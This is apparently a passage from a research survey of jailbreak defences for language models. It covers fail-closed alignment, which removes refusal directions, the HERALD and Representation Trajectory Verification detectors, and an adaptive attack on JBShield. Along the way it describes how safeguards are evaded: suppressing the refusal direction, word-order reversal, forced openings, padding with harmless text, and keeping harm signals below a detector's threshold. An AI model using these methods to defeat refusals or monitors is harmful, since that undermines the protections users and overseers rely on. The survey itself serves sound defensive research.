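DeepRefusal removes the same direction throughout training, so the model could move its refusal to a new direction that is just as easy to suppress. Llama 2 7B shows some sign of this. Removing the original direction no longer worked after training, but removing a direction recomputed from the trained model gave an attack success rate of 36.9%.

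Coalson and Hong designed fail-closed alignment in February 2026 to prevent this. The name comes from safety engineering, where a system fails closed if a partial breakdown leaves it locked. Their training runs for ten rounds. In each round, they search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, add it to the list, remove every direction on the list from all layers and tokens, and train the model to refuse harmful prompts anyway. With $q_1,\dots,q_k$ as perpendicular unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, the edit is

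$$h' = h-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(q_j\cdot h)\,q_j$$

On harmless prompts they leave the activations alone and train the model to keep its original answers.

They tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six attacks, and re-optimised the automatic attacks against each defended model. Average attack success fell from about 28% to 1.6%, compared with 3.3% for DeepRefusal. The defended models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, more than with any rival defence. But that average includes everyday instructions that models rarely refuse. On XSTest, compliance fell from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 7B and from 100% to 76% in Gemma 2 9B, even though training had included other questions from the same test.

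To check whether the new directions were independent, Coalson and Hong removed all ten together from the trained Llama 3 8B. Attack success on plain harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1%. The same test raised success to 97% in a comparison model where each training round had removed only the newest direction. Learning several refusal directions is therefore not enough, because they can still depend on each other.

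The 1% figure also implies that something besides the ten directions makes the model refuse, since it still refuses after losing all of them. The last five directions were barely active on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds produced nonlinear mechanisms their method cannot find. The model had been trained against much the same removal, so the test does not cover directions outside the list. When Coalson and Hong searched the trained Llama 3 8B for a new direction, removing it alone gave a success rate of 17%.

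Jailbreaks still weakened the five active directions in this model by 10% to 58%, depending on the attack and the direction, but enough of the signal remained for the model to refuse. This is good support for the view that suppression matters, and a smaller experiment adds causal evidence. In a version of Gemma 2 9B with a different defence, an attack that reverses word order reduced the refusal signal by 96.4% and succeeded 82% of the time. Restoring the refusal direction during generation cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

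The overall attack success rates are weaker support. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model against harmful changes to its activations without looking for refusal directions, averaged 2.1%, which was not statistically significantly different from 1.6%. Evidently, a model can become about as robust without training that deliberately builds several refusal directions.

The defence is again limited against forced openings. They succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time against the fail-closed Llama 3 8B, almost the same rate as against DeepRefusal's version without harmful openings. The other models resisted better, and three of them kept the success rate at or below 5.5%, so training against suppression sometimes helps with continuation too.

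### Following the signal through the layers

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* builds a detector, HERALD, from how the harm reading rises across the model's layers. HERALD summarises each prompt's trajectory in seven numbers, including the final reading, the total rise, how steadily the reading climbs and the layer where it first becomes high. A very small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the prompt. If harm emerges gradually across layers, the trajectory should reveal jailbreaks that a single reading misses.

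On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the OLMo 2 7B version of the detector had an F1 score of 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best of four separate guard models. The paper reports that the detector beat every guard on this dataset with all four of its underlying models, but the scores it gives for the other three, 92.1 to 95.8, are lower than the best guard's. With OLMo, the final harm reading alone scored 96.3. Adding the trajectory's shape raised the score by only 2.1 points, so most of the detector's success does not depend on how the harm reading develops.

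The detector did worse on ordinary toxic or borderline content. With OLMo, it trailed the best guard by 4.3 points on ToxicChat and 8.4 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* attributes this partly to implicit harm, such as stereotypes, which produces no steady rise. Adding 200 tokens of harmless text after a jailbreak also lowered F1 in Llama 3.1 8B from 86.3 to 81.5. The detector reads only the last token, which the added text influences, much as the distraction account predicts. Using the highest reading from any layer reduced the loss to about two points.

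### When the attacker knows the defence

All these results could change if attackers design prompts around the defence. *JBShield* looks for both a harm concept and a compliance concept, then strengthens the first and weakens the second. Its developers tested it against suffix attacks modified to evade it, and reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that because the detector needs both signals, an attacker who knows the defence can evade it by keeping the harm signal below its threshold. If an attack can lower the harm signal and still succeed, the harm concept that *JBShield* relies on survived in the attacks people happened to study but does not have to survive for a jailbreak to work. However, a lower signal does not prove that the model stopped recognising the harm, because the signal may partly measure refusal.

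Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures a prompt's cosine similarity to the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers. It flags the prompt if those numbers are far, by Mahalanobis distance, from the patterns for ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. Setting it up requires no examples of jailbreaks. Against the attack that had defeated *JBShield*, its AUROC was 0.99.

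The detector works because the jailbreaks produced patterns unlike those of harmless or harmful prompts. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks occupy separate regions, and counts against the idea that a successful jailbreak must look harmless. It is not direct evidence of whether the model recognises harm, since all 15 numbers measure refusal.

Derya and Sunar also attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. They argue that the attacker has conflicting goals, since the prompt has to suppress refusal while matching the refusal readings of a harmless prompt. Taking many readings would not be enough by itself to stop attacks, because earlier attacks had evaded detectors that applied the same distance measure to thousands of activation values. But Derya and Sunar studied only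 optimised suffixes, and a persona or a rewritten request might produce a more ordinary pattern of readings.

The other defences have faced less demanding tests. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed around HARC, and retraining its Llama 3.1 8B version on about 160 harmful examples undid the defence. The trajectory detector has not been tested against an attacker who knows its directions. Coalson and Hong let attackers optimise against the defended models and also tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request. With that many attempts, the success rate was 14% for Llama 2 7B and 12% for Gemma 2 2B, far below the 98% and 82% without the defence but far above the roughly 1% that the two defended models averaged in the main tests.
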